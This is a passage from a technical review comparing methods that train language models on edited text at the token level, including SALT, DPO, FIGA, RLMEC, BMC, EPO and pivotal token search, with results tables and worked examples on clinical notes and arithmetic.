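| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | large | +0.19 | −0.17 |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | small | +2.84 | +4.04 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | large | +0.12 | +0.29 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | small | +2.44 | +2.47 |

DPO did much better with the small edits, even though these left more words shared between the original and edited texts. SALT also improved. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the alignment, because large edits lead it to mark the wrong words. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of edit size, because GPT-4 also followed the instructions better.

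The results favor SALT more clearly when the edits improve a weak model's drafts, which is closer to what doctors do. With GPT-4's edits, GPT-2 scored 36.95 after SALT, 34.51 after likelihood training and 34.30 after DPO. DPO still improved both measures of factual accuracy. Llama-2 did much worse with these edits than with likelihood training.

Other work suggests that DPO-style training can learn from nearly identical texts. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people marked phrases they disliked, and a model rewrote those phrases one at a time from left to right. Training on pairs of consecutive versions worked better than training on ordinary rankings or complete rewrites.

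Shared words may also be a problem for likelihood training. *HelpSteer3* (2025) describes using human edits to train a model to revise responses. Because the edits keep most of the original tokens, the model could reduce its loss on most tokens just by copying.

A simpler explanation for DPO's poor result is that SALT also trains the model to write the edited note, while plain DPO doesn't. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two texts' log-likelihoods, so the loss can fall even while both texts become less likely. A fairer comparison would add a likelihood loss to DPO.

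*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) tested that combination on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, though not on clinical text. Another language model played a user with hidden style preferences. A thorough user edited each training response to meet all of the preferences, while a partial user edited it to meet only some of them. The table shows how much the thorough user still had to edit after training, measured as word edits divided by the response's length.

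| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Likelihood | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and likelihood | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

DPO beat likelihood training in three of the four settings but failed badly on summaries with thorough edits. The two versions of those summaries had little in common, so shared words can't have caused the failure. Adding the likelihood loss fixed it and improved results on summaries with partial edits, but worsened results on emails with partial edits. Misra and colleagues didn't test SALT or any other method that marks tokens.

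The evidence for SALT over DPO on doctors' own edits comes from one small model and one small dataset. With a 7-billion-parameter model and edits written by GPT-4, the two methods have practically equal ROUGE-L scores. Medical students preferred SALT's summaries to those from likelihood training 74% of the time, and DPO's 60% of the time, but they reviewed only 50 summaries.

### Edits based on information the model didn't have

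An alignment can correctly identify every changed word and still produce bad training labels. A doctor may add a test result that arrived after the visit, or replace "aspirin", which the patient mentioned, with the drug listed in the chart. The model could not have derived either change from the conversation. Training it on the added result teaches it to invent test results, and penalizing "aspirin" teaches it to depart from what the patient said.

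In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 visits documented with a product from Abridge, the company where the SALT study was also done. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's input doesn't support. They also caution against SALT's assumption that every edit by a clinician is a suitable training target.

Because real edits are private, Jeong and colleagues built a public test from hospital records. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters drafted summaries of hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the content and style of the clinician's summary. Jeong and colleagues then trained each model on its edited drafts using the ordinary likelihood objective, without marking tokens.

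The summaries became more like the clinicians', but less faithful to the records. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a score for shared medical concepts rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while an accuracy rating on a scale of 1 to 5 fell from 3.39 to 1.94. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays and found that the records better supported the untrained model's summary in eight.

To prevent this, Jeong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 split the changes into single-purpose edits and undo those that the records didn't support. Training on the remaining edits kept most of the improvement and largely preserved accuracy. For nine of the ten stays, the nurse practitioners rated the new summaries as at least as well supported as the untrained model's. On a sample of edits to one model's drafts, the filter's judgments of whether the records supported an edit matched clinicians' 78% of the time.

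Yao and colleagues note that an edit may also reflect one doctor's taste rather than an error. Such edits are harder to filter out. When Jeong and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to separate personal preferences from generally useful edits, it agreed with the experts on only 13 of 25. Removing the supposed preferences as well made two of the models more faithful to the records, but lost some of the improvement in content.

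The same filter could run before SALT's alignment, but the rewards would need to change. If the filter undoes the replacement of "aspirin", the word appears in both versions, so SALT makes it more likely even though the doctor rejected it. Giving the words the filter restores a weight of zero would avoid both the unfair penalty and the unwanted reward.

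## Revisions written by a language model to stay close to the original

Suppose a model has to fill the gap in the series 1.25, 7.5, __, 270, 1620. It correctly writes that each number is six times the one before, but then picks answer B instead of C. The reference solution has almost the same wording but lacks the words "step by step". A word diff marks those three words in the model's solution as well as "B", although only "B" is wrong.

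*Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution in which only "B" has to change if a stronger model corrects it and changes as little as possible. Any alignment will find that change. Several training methods rely on this idea, requesting edits that are easy to align rather than improving the alignment.

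### How FIGA makes its revisions

The method that Guo and colleagues proposed, called FIGA, applies this idea to general questions and instructions:

1. Alpaca-7B, a small model fine-tuned to follow instructions, answers a question for which a reference answer exists.
2. A reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, scores both answers. The pair is useful only if Alpaca's answer scores below 1, the reference scores above 3, and the gap is more than 3.5.
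3. GPT-3.5 compares the two answers and names the main weakness of Alpaca's: inaccurate content, missing detail, poor structure, or something else, such as harmful content.
4. GPT-3.5 revises Alpaca's answer, using a prompt written for that weakness. The prompts for inaccuracy and missing detail ask for an edit distance "as low as possible".

This produced 17,333 pairs at an estimated cost of $21. Turning Alpaca's answer into the revision takes 39.38 edits on average, compared with 75.69 for the reference. The average reward score is −1.07 for Alpaca's answers, 1.78 for the revisions and 3.94 for the references. The revisions therefore need about half as many edits as the references and achieve slightly more than half of the improvement in reward.

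The alignment depends on what is wrong with Alpaca's answer. When GPT-3.5 adds missing detail, most edits are insertions, which mark no words in Alpaca's answer. When it restructures an answer, sentences can move, and Levenshtein distance then marks the same words for a penalty in one place and a reward in another. Such cases were probably rare, since people found structural problems in only one of 20 sampled answers.

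### FIGA's loss and its filter

FIGA aligns tokens by Levenshtein distance and minimizes

−α × (sum of log p over new tokens in the revision) + β × (sum of log p over removed tokens in the original),

where p is a token's probability given the question and the preceding tokens of the same answer. Guo and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.5.

The second term has no lower limit and, unlike the unlikelihood loss, pushes hardest on tokens that are already unlikely. Guo and colleagues therefore penalize a removed token only if −log p is below 0.6, meaning the model gives it a probability above about 0.55.

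The next table shows how much this filter affects the average score on seven tests, which include knowledge questions, tests for social bias and ratings by ChatGPT.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 34.9 |
| No penalties | 34.2 |
| Penalties on all removed tokens | 28.1 |
| Penalties only on removed tokens that fail the filter | 29.3 |
| Rewards of 0.3 for kept tokens as well | 33.0 |
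| Reference answers in place of revisions | 31.1 |

With the filter, penalties add 0.7 points compared with using no penalties. Penalizing every token the alignment marked, without the filter, subtracts 6.1 points. Wrong marks may contribute to this drop, but the unlimited push on unlikely tokens is a more probable cause, because removing those tokens solves the problem.

Using the references instead of the revisions lowers the score by 3.8 points. This supports using small edits, but it doesn't show that the alignment is the reason, because the revisions are also closer to what Alpaca would write, which makes them easier to learn.

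One experiment replaces the alignment with a rule that rewards a word of the revision only if the word occurs nowhere in the original. This is Grangier and Auli's rule applied to the revision instead of the original. Levenshtein distance averaged 34.2 across seven benchmarks and the absence rule 32.7, but most of the gap comes from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the scores were 37.0 and 29.3. On the other six, the average gap is about half a point. TruthfulQA scores also varied widely with the amount of training data, from 26.3 with 4,000 pairs to 42.0 with all of them. Neither version uses penalties, so the comparison doesn't test which tokens to penalize.

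The full FIGA method scored 3.2 points higher than Alpaca and 1.8 points higher than proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that trains a model on the reward model's scores for its own answers. PPO used about 85,000 examples in that comparison. When trained only on FIGA's data, it scored 31.5, slightly below Alpaca's 31.7. TruthfulQA accounts for more than a third of FIGA's gain over Alpaca.

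### Learning to correct with few changes

The method of Chen and colleagues, called RLMEC, trains a second model to make minimal corrections and uses that model's probabilities as rewards:

1. The model in training solves exercises, and the trainer collects its wrong solutions.
2. Claude 2 receives the question, a reference solution and the wrong solution. It identifies the first wrong step, then rewrites the solution from there with minimal changes. Handmade examples in the prompt show rewrites that change very few tokens.
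3. A rewriting model learns both tasks from Claude's answers.
4. The rewriting model reads each new solution and gives a probability for every token. In a wrong solution, a token with a probability below 0.5 gets a penalty equal to the shortfall, up to a maximum of 0.1.

These penalties don't require aligning the tokens of two texts, so ties between alignments can't arise. A model that has learned to change very little gives a high probability to any token it would keep, so "B" should get a penalty but "step by step" should not.

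RLMEC uses Levenshtein distance only in a second part of the training, where the model learns to write the corrected solution. Tokens that the rewrite replaced or added get the full weight, and the others get less. A marking error only changes the weight of a token in a correct solution, so it does far less harm than in FIGA.

RLMEC raised the average accuracy of a model with 13 billion parameters from 64.70% to 68.61% on question answering and from 41.04% to 44.31% on math. When Chen and colleagues removed token-level supervision, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 0.7 points on three tests and rose by 0.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. When they removed the second part of the training, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 58.15% to 7.35%. This also removed the corrected solutions altogether, so the drop doesn't measure what the Levenshtein weights contributed.

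### Building the better response from the worse one

The two responses in a DPO pair usually come from separate attempts, so they may differ in many ways unrelated to quality. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 edit the worse response, using the better one as a guide, and then replaced the better response with the edited version. For question answering and math, they prompted GPT-4 to make the minimal changes needed, "changing the fewest words".

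Their method, BMC, finds the differing tokens in both responses by Levenshtein distance and gives each of them the weight

1 + min(1/p, δ),

where p is the token's current probability and δ is a cap, set between 2 and 3. Shared tokens have a weight of 1. The less likely the model finds a differing token, the more that token counts.

Jiang and colleagues give more weight to unlikely tokens in the edited response because the model still has to learn them. They also penalize unlikely tokens more in the worse response, although a wrong token with a high probability might seem to need the strongest penalty. They made this choice after grouping the differing tokens into unbroken spans. During training, the model gave low probabilities to the first token of a wrong span and much higher ones to the tokens after it. These later tokens follow naturally once the wrong phrase has begun, so they are penalized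 less. In *GAW-PO* (2026), token weights found without a diff also tend to be largest near the point where a response goes wrong.

FIGA's filter does the reverse. The table applies both rules to "salbutamol", with the same probabilities as before and δ set to 3.

| Token | Probability | Weight in FIGA | Weight in BMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| `_sal` | 0.30 | 0 | 4.00 |
| `but` | 0.95 | 0.5 | 2.05 |
| `am` | 0.98 | 0.5 | 2.02 |
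| `ol` | 0.99 | 0.5 | 2.01 |

FIGA drops the penalty on `_sal`, the token where the model chose the wrong drug, and keeps the penalties on the tokens that complete the drug's name. BMC gives `_sal` the most weight. This is safer in BMC because it trains with DPO, whose updates on a pair shrink once the model clearly prefers the better response, while FIGA's penalty doesn't weaken in this way.

The next table separates the effect of the edited pairs from that of the weights. The first two result columns give average accuracy, and the last two give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval2 for two models.

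| Training | Question answering | Math | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.0 | 47.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| FIGA | 55.8 | 44.6 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| DPO, original pairs | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 |
| DPO, original pairs, with weights | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| DPO, edited pairs | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 18.6 |
| DPO, edited pairs, with weights (BMC) | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 20.8 |

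In every column, the edited pairs help more than the weights do. The weights add 0.5 to 2.2 points with the edited pairs, but they also add 0.5 to 1.7 points with the original pairs, whose responses were written separately. The alignment may produce good enough marks in both cases, or BMC may tolerate bad ones, since a wrong mark, as in RLHF-V, only strengthens a change that DPO already makes to a token's probability.

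FIGA scored below its starting model in three of the four columns. Chen and colleagues also found that it lowered question-answering accuracy from 58.89% to 54.88% with a 7-billion-parameter model. The formula that Jiang and colleagues give for FIGA omits the filter on penalized tokens. If they also omitted it from their experiments, the results of Guo and colleagues suggest that this alone could explain the poor scores.

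Jiang and colleagues also tried the opposite edit, in which GPT-4 makes the better response worse. With Llama 3, this gave a win rate of 18.9%, compared with 22.4% when GPT-4 improved the worse response. They suggest that language models are bad at imitating subtle mistakes because they are trained to write well.

### A reward model trained on minimal edits

A reward model normally gives one score to a whole response. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes one that scores every token. Claude 2 made minimal changes to the less preferred responses in an existing dataset, and the reward model learned to give the edited version a higher average score per token than the original. The researchers then used PPO to train a language model on the token scores.

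The formula separates changed tokens from unchanged ones by comparing the two responses position by position, the tenth token with the tenth, without aligning them first. If the responses have the same length and unchanged tokens have the same score in both, the unchanged tokens cancel and only the changed ones remain in the loss.

A single inserted word makes this comparison fail, because it shifts every later word by one place. In one of their examples, the original is a 98-word explanation of a type of machine learning system. Claude's first change is to insert "synthetic" before "data points" in the second sentence. Counted in words, the position rule marks 67 of the 98 words as changed, while Levenshtein distance marks eight or nine.

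(The uncertainty comes from a tie. Claude turned "data points" into "more realistic synthetic data". An alignment can keep "data", insert three words and delete "points", or it can replace both words and insert two. Either way takes four edits.)

The wrong marks matter only if training uses the shortened loss, because the full loss averages over all tokens, whether or not they are marked as changed.

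Claude, acting as judge, preferred the resulting model's answers to a fixed reference model's 51.6% of the time, compared with 46.5% for ordinary PPO. Most of this gain came from the edited data, since training on the same data with one score per response gave a win rate of 51.2%. Each figure has a margin of 1.8 points, so the token scores added no measurable improvement. Because one version of Claude wrote the edits and another judged the results, some of the gain could also reflect Claude's preference for its own style.

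### Whether models keep their edits small

Claude revised the 98-word answer with about 40 word edits, four fifths of them insertions, including a new sentence at the end. None of the eight or nine marked words was a mistake, so a trainer who penalized them would be penalizing acceptable text. Claude replaced "fake" with "artificially generated" and "image generation" with "generating realistic images", for example. Claude was asked twice to make minimal changes, but it was also asked for a more helpful response, and it had no reference answer to show what was wrong.

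The averages for other datasets are also high. FIGA's revisions average about 143 tokens, so 39.38 edits amount to more than a quarter of the text. Jiang and colleagues sorted their instruction data into six groups by the edit distance between the two responses, on a scale where 0 means identical. GPT-4's editing reduced the distance from 0.57 to 0.45 in the closest group and from 0.76 to 0.61 in the fourth. The edited pairs are easier to align than the originals, but they still differ far more than pairs corrected by a doctor.

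It is hard to tell how many of those changes were unnecessary, because nobody knows the smallest edit that would have fixed each response. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided this problem by using code. They inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 working programs and asked models to repair them. Undoing the inserted bugs is a known minimal repair, so they could measure how much more of the program, as a share of its tokens, a model changed than this repair would.

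With a plain request to fix the program, the average excess was 0.195. Adding a request to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced it by only about a third, to 0.131. The excess fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings, so models do follow the instruction, and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, the excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7 made small edits even without the instruction.

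Some of the remaining changes are legitimate alternatives. When people checked 100 working repairs with a high excess, they found unnecessary edits in 82.3% of the cases they could decide. The programs were short, averaging about ten lines, and a bug in code has a clearer boundary than a weakness in an essay, so models asked to improve prose may well stray further from the original.

Training can reduce the excess more than prompting can. After reinforcement learning, a model repaired 78.2% of programs with unfamiliar types of bugs, with an excess of only 0.050. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of minimal repairs worked less well because the model became too specialized in the types of bugs it had seen. A trainer who needs many small edits could therefore train an editing model first, as Chen and colleagues did with their rewriting model.

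### Short replies in therapy dialogues

*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai et al., 2026) used minimal edits to train models that practice conversation with autistic children. A therapist should not praise a wrong answer or follow the child off the subject, but language models tend to do both. GPT-4.1 corrected replies that made either mistake, with minimal changes, and wrote bad versions of replies that were already good.

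The program finds the changed tokens by matching the longest shared run first, as *difflib* does. For Chinese text, it can compare characters instead and map the result back to tokens. DPO then weights changed tokens in the bad reply by 2 and shared tokens by 0.5, and leaves the good reply unweighted.

The pairs in the training data were only 37% similar by edit distance, and those replying to a child who had changed the subject were 26% similar. The replies are only 13 to 17 characters long, so even a small change in strategy replaces most of the text.

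Even so, asking for minimal edits helped. Lai and colleagues made a second set of pairs without that instruction and trained each method on both sets. The table gives the share of 182 test replies that GPT-4.1 judged to have avoided the mistake. The second method, from *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme*, computes weights without a diff.

| Method | Minimal edits requested | Not requested |
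|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 86.81 | 84.07 |
| Optimal transport weights | 90.11 | 89.01 |
| TD-DPO | 92.31 | 87.91 |

Without the instruction, TD-DPO fell the most, by 4.4 points (eight replies), and dropped below the method based on optimal transport. This would be expected if its marks become less reliable as the edits grow. But the two methods are only two to four replies apart, with or without the instruction, so their order could easily be due to chance.

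The experiment also gives some support to Yao and colleagues' suspicion that plain DPO does damage through shared tokens. Plain DPO changed the probabilities of these tokens more than TD-DPO did. Its replies also grew from an average of 9.5 tokens to 17.8 and became more repetitive, while TD-DPO's stayed short. But lowering the weight of shared tokens almost to zero made the results worse.

### What the methods compared

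All five methods work with tokens. None of the papers describes a rule for breaking ties or a way to recognize moved text.

| Method | How it finds changes | What the marks control | Test of the alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIGA | Levenshtein distance | which tokens get rewards and penalties | absence rule, for rewards only |
| RLMEC | Levenshtein distance | emphasis within the corrected solution | none |
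| BMC | Levenshtein distance | extra weight in both responses | none |
| Xu and colleagues | same position | which tokens count in the shortened loss | none |
| TD-DPO | longest shared run first | weights in the worse reply | none |

A trainer could test directly whether the choice of alignment matters by marking the same pairs with two different alignments, training one model on each set of marks, and comparing the results. This would require no new revisions. Counting how many marks differ would be even easier, since it needs no training. If hardly any differ, the edits are small enough that the choice of alignment doesn't matter.

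## One correction that forces later changes

Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question with "12 boxes of 15 pens make 170 pens; with 20 more, 190", and a teacher corrects the two results to 180 and 200. Levenshtein distance, word diffs, TER and the rule for absent words all mark both numbers, and there are no ties between alignments to break. But the model's only mistake was in the multiplication. Its addition was correct, since 170 plus 20 is 190, and the teacher changed the second number only because the first had changed.

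In a cascading edit, one correction forces later changes. Grammar causes many of these edits. When an editor turns "The nurse checks her notes before she calls" into "The nurses check their notes before they call", five of the eight words change, but the editor made only one decision, to use the plural.

Numbered lists can also produce ties between alignments. Suppose a doctor deletes the second drug from "1. aspirin 2. ibuprofen 3. metformin 4. insulin 5. lisinopril" and renumbers the rest. A word diff always marks "ibuprofen" and "5.". It must also mark either "3." or "metformin", and either "4." or "insulin", because each of those numbers now follows the drug it used to precede. All four combinations need six edits, so a trainer could penalize two drugs that the doctor kept. Penalizing "3." and "4." instead is hardly better, since they were the right numbers when the model wrote them.

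### What the second penalty does

By the chain rule, the log-probability of a text is a sum with one term per token, and each term depends on all the tokens before it. If each number is a single token, the two marked terms are:

- log p(170 | "12 boxes of 15 pens make")
- log p(190 | "12 boxes of 15 pens make 170 pens; with 20 more,")

Penalizing 170 lowers the first term, which is where the model went wrong. Penalizing 190 lowers the second, whose context still contains 170. The model learns not to write 190 after "170 pens; with 20 more", although that addition is correct, and the probability that 190 loses goes to other continuations, including wrong sums. If the model also trains on the teacher's version, it gets a reward for an equally correct addition, writing 200 after "180 pens; with 20 more".

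It would be better for a model that had written 170 to go back and correct the mistake. But the penalty doesn't train it to do this, because neither text contains an example of self-correction.

A valid step usually has a high probability, which makes the problem worse for some losses. The table assumes the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to 170 and 0.95 to 190.

| Number | Push from log p | Push from −log(1 − p) | FIGA's filter | Weight in BMC |
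|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 0.60 | 0.40 | no penalty | 3.50 |
| 190 | 0.05 | 0.95 | penalty | 2.05 |

The unlikelihood loss, which SALT uses, pushes more than twice as hard against the correct sum, 190, as against the mistake. FIGA's filter drops the penalty on the mistake and keeps the one on the correct sum. BMC gives the mistake more weight but still gives 190 about twice the weight of an unchanged token.

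### Pivot tokens in grammar correction

Edit-wise Preference Optimization (EPO), which Liang and colleagues published in 2025, gives the most weight to the token where each edit begins. It trains language models to correct grammar:

1. A model that has already learned basic grammar correction proposes ten corrections of a faulty sentence.
2. The proposal with the largest edit distance from the human correction becomes the rejected text, and the human correction becomes the preferred one.
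3. ERRANT groups the differences between the two into edits.
4. The first token of each edit becomes a pivot token.

To test whether pivots matter, Liang and colleagues replaced the pivot tokens in rejected sentences with the correct ones, then either left the rest of the sentence unchanged or had the model regenerate the tokens that followed. Regenerating them raised the F0.5 score, which weights precision more heavily than recall, by 6.7 points on one dataset and 5.2 on another.

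This suggests that many later errors depended on the pivot. But the model also got to retry the rest of the sentence with part of the right answer already in place. A stricter test would also let the model rewrite the same tokens without correcting the pivot first.

EPO's loss is a weighted form of DPO. For each sentence, it computes

S = sum of w × (log p − log p_ref),

where p_ref is the token's probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. For the model LLaMA2-7B, the weight w is 8 for pivot tokens, 4 for other tokens inside an edit and 1 for the rest. The loss is then

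−log σ(β × (S_preferred − S_rejected) − λ),

where σ is the logistic function, β sets the strength of the preference, and λ is a margin, set to 1 for this model. The next table shows F0.5 scores on two English test sets, CoNLL-2014 and BEA-2019, and separates the effects of the weights.

| Training | LLaMA2, CoNLL | LLaMA2, BEA | Mistral, CoNLL | Mistral, BEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 67.64 | 72.26 | 68.86 | 73.37 |
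| DPO | 67.44 | 72.55 | 69.26 | 73.53 |
| DPO with a margin | 67.90 | 73.05 | 69.36 | 74.01 |
| The same, with all edit tokens weighted equally | 68.39 | 74.40 | 69.70 | 75.41 |
| Full EPO | 68.95 | 74.75 | 70.26 | 75.91 |

EPO beats DPO by 1.0 to 2.4 points. The extra weight on pivots adds a small gain in all four columns, 0.35 to 0.56 points. On the BEA test, weighting the edits at all adds more, about 1.4 points. In Chinese, EPO beats DPO by 1.5 to 4.4 points.

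EPO improves on DPO mostly by leaving correct words alone. With LLaMA2 on the BEA test, EPO made 1,111 unnecessary corrections and DPO made 1,450, though EPO missed slightly more errors (1,945 versus 1,899). The choice of rejected text matters much more than the pivot weight. When Liang and colleagues used the learner's original sentence as the rejected text, F0.5 on the BEA test fell from 74.75 to 37.67, because the model learned to change too much.

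EPO does not solve the pens problem. ERRANT ends an edit at every kept word, and the kept words "pens; with 20 more" are between the two numbers, so each number is a separate edit and both are pivots with a weight of 8. EPO can reduce the weight of later tokens within an edit, but not the weight of a later edit that an earlier one made necessary.

### Marking only the first divergence

A trainer could instead mark only the first token at which the two texts differ. In the pens text, this marks 170 but not 190. The program compares the texts from the left until they differ, so it needs no alignment and has no ties to break. The rule also handles some omissions. For example, when "Denies" is missing before "chest pain", it marks "chest".

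Plain DPO does not single out the first divergence in this way. *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) argues that a preference update raises probabilities exactly where two solutions differ. But DPO also acts on the shared words after the first change, as in the aspirin edit. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAB-PO* that this matters most for records in JSON, a structured data format, where shared brackets and field names far outnumber the tokens that determine whether the record is correct.

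*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) compares a model before and after DPO training, token by token, and finds the largest differences near the beginning of a response. The paper concludes that the preference data carry most of their signal there. But a model usually has the most options at the start of a response, so the pattern doesn't show that the first difference causes the later ones.

The rule fails when the first difference is only a matter of style. If the teacher had also changed "make" to "contain", the rule would mark "make" and miss 170. Liang and colleagues give a real case in which the source sentence is "He might be wanted to guard the national image" and the right correction is "He might want to guard the national image". The rejected output begins "He could be wanted". The texts first differ at "could", which is an unnecessary but harmless change, while the error is in "be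 wanted".

The rule also misses every independent mistake after the first. If the model had written 195 instead of 190, its addition would have been wrong too, but the rule would still mark only 170.

*GAW-PO* finds token weights without a diff. It reduces the penalty on a rejected token when it estimates that the penalty would interfere with the preferred behavior, and it never raises the penalty above DPO's. In the pens text, if the model uses the same arithmetic to produce 190 after 170 and 200 after 180, penalizing 190 works against rewarding 200, so a method of this kind might reduce the penalty on 190.

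### Labelling steps up to the first error

The same problem arises with whole steps when researchers check mathematical reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to train a model that judges reasoning. It used labels only up to the first incorrect step, partly to limit labelling costs.

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask only for the earliest error in a solution, because they consider it debatable whether later steps that build on an error are correct. If a solution finds x = 2 where it should have found x = 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still use the wrong value. The same reasoning applies directly to the pens.

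Other projects do label the later steps, but they use different rules. The table applies three rules to the pens text and to a possible later step in which the model corrects itself.

| Rule | "170" | "190" | "Wait, 12 × 15 is 180" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | wrong | no label | no label |
| Count everything from the first error on as wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Count steps that build on an error as wrong, and steps that correct it as right | wrong | wrong | right |

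*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) uses the second rule and *Beyond the First Error* (2025) uses the third. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids the dispute by labelling beginnings of solutions instead of single steps. A beginning is wrong if it contains any error, so every longer beginning of the same solution is wrong too.

*AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer distinction for reasoning about sound recordings. A later step is wrong if it adds a new error, treats an earlier one as a fact or reinforces a wrong line of reasoning. Under this rule, 190 would still be wrong because it takes 170 as given, but the mistake would not make later steps wrong if they don't rely on it. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, likewise does not count an unchanged step as wrong just because an earlier step is.

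Labeling 190 as wrong is reasonable when the labels train a judge, because a solution that has reached 190 is unlikely to reach the correct answer. But using the same label to penalize tokens discourages a correct addition.

First-error labels take a lot of expert work to collect. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and had three to five of them label each solution. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. The first three annotators agreed on 66.7% of the faulty solutions kept for grade-school problems, but on only 47.8% of those kept for the hardest set.

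The position of the first error also depends on the standard. *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true, while ProcessBench ignores a missing justification unless it affects the solution's validity. Automatic labels don't yet remove the need for people. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a judge trained on automatically generated labels did very poorly at finding first errors.

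### Training on a new step

A trainer who knows the first wrong step can remove the cascade of later changes from the training data altogether. Step-DPO, as *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes it, keeps the correct steps before the error as context and compares one wrong next step with one right one. In the pens example, it would compare 170 with 180 after the same words, and 190 would never appear. However, this requires finding the error and producing the right step. When *Step-KTO* (2025) reproduced the method, it used a 70-billion-parameter model for this and dropped questions still unsolved after eight attempts.

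In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) have the model itself compare its failed solution with a reference solution, find its first wrong step and write a replacement. They tested this on 334 problems, each of which the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. For the next table, the model generated 32 continuations from each starting point.

| Continued from | Correct answers | Problems solved at least once |
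|---|---|---|
| the original wrong step | 0.071% | 29 |
| just before the wrong step | 0.073% | 31 |
| a replacement step | 1.56% | 80 |
| a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |

Removing the wrong step made almost no difference unless the model also got a better one. On problems this hard, penalizing the right token may therefore achieve little without also rewarding a good alternative. The success rate was still very low, and most of the gain depended on having a reference solution. Finding the error is also harder in long solutions, where over 60% of the first errors came after the 50th step.

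*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no reference solution. The model predicts where it first went wrong, returns to the step before, and writes several new continuations. Training then rewards or penalizes only the new tokens, according to whether each continuation reaches the right answer. The predictions are sometimes wrong, and the model succeeded nearly twice as often when the retained steps contained no error as when they still included the real mistake. The method beat standard reinforcement learning on a set of ten benchmarks, but it does not fully remove the pens problem. If a new continuation also writes 170 and then 190, training penalizes both numbers.

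### Measuring what one token changes

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a language model from Microsoft, describes a way to find important tokens without an editor or a diff. It is called pivotal token search:

1. Take a complete answer to a question whose correct answer is known.
2. Estimate the chance of success at a given point by having the model finish the answer many times from there and checking the results.
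3. Split the answer in two. If the chance of success changes enough between the start and end of a part, split that part again.
4. Stop at single tokens, and keep those that change the chance sharply.
5. Build DPO pairs that share the same beginning and differ in one token, where one choice raises the chance of success and the other lowers it.

Suppose that 60% of continuations from "12 boxes of 15 pens make" end in 200, but only 2% do once the model has written 170. Writing 190 then lowers the chance of ending in 200 from 2% to zero. With a threshold of 20 percentage points, the search keeps 170 and ignores 190. A trainer wants this result because 190 did almost no further damage.

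A pivotal token isn't always a mistake, though. In one of the report's examples, a model can solve an equation by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but this model succeeds more often with the first. Penalizing the second may improve the model's answers, even though an editor would have no reason to correct it.

The next table shows Phi-4's scores after ordinary fine-tuning and after two kinds of DPO. The second kind uses whole responses that GPT-4o judged. GPQA contains difficult science questions, MATH contains competition problems, and ArenaHard uses a GPT-4 model to judge general answers.

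| Training | GPQA | MATH | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 47.3 | 77.1 | 56.7 |
| Pivotal tokens | 53.6 | 80.5 | 66.5 |
| Judged responses | 52.4 | 77.6 | 69.8 |
| Both | 56.1 | 80.4 | 75.4 |

Training on pivotal tokens helped more on science and math, and training on judged responses helped more on ArenaHard. The two kinds of training used different questions and different amounts of data, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of targeting single tokens.

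The search works only where a program can check the answer, which rules out most clinical notes and essays. The Phi-4 team limited it to questions with a success rate between 20% and 80%, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard ones. If one token raises the chance of success and another in the same part lowers it by as much, the search misses both because the part shows no overall change.

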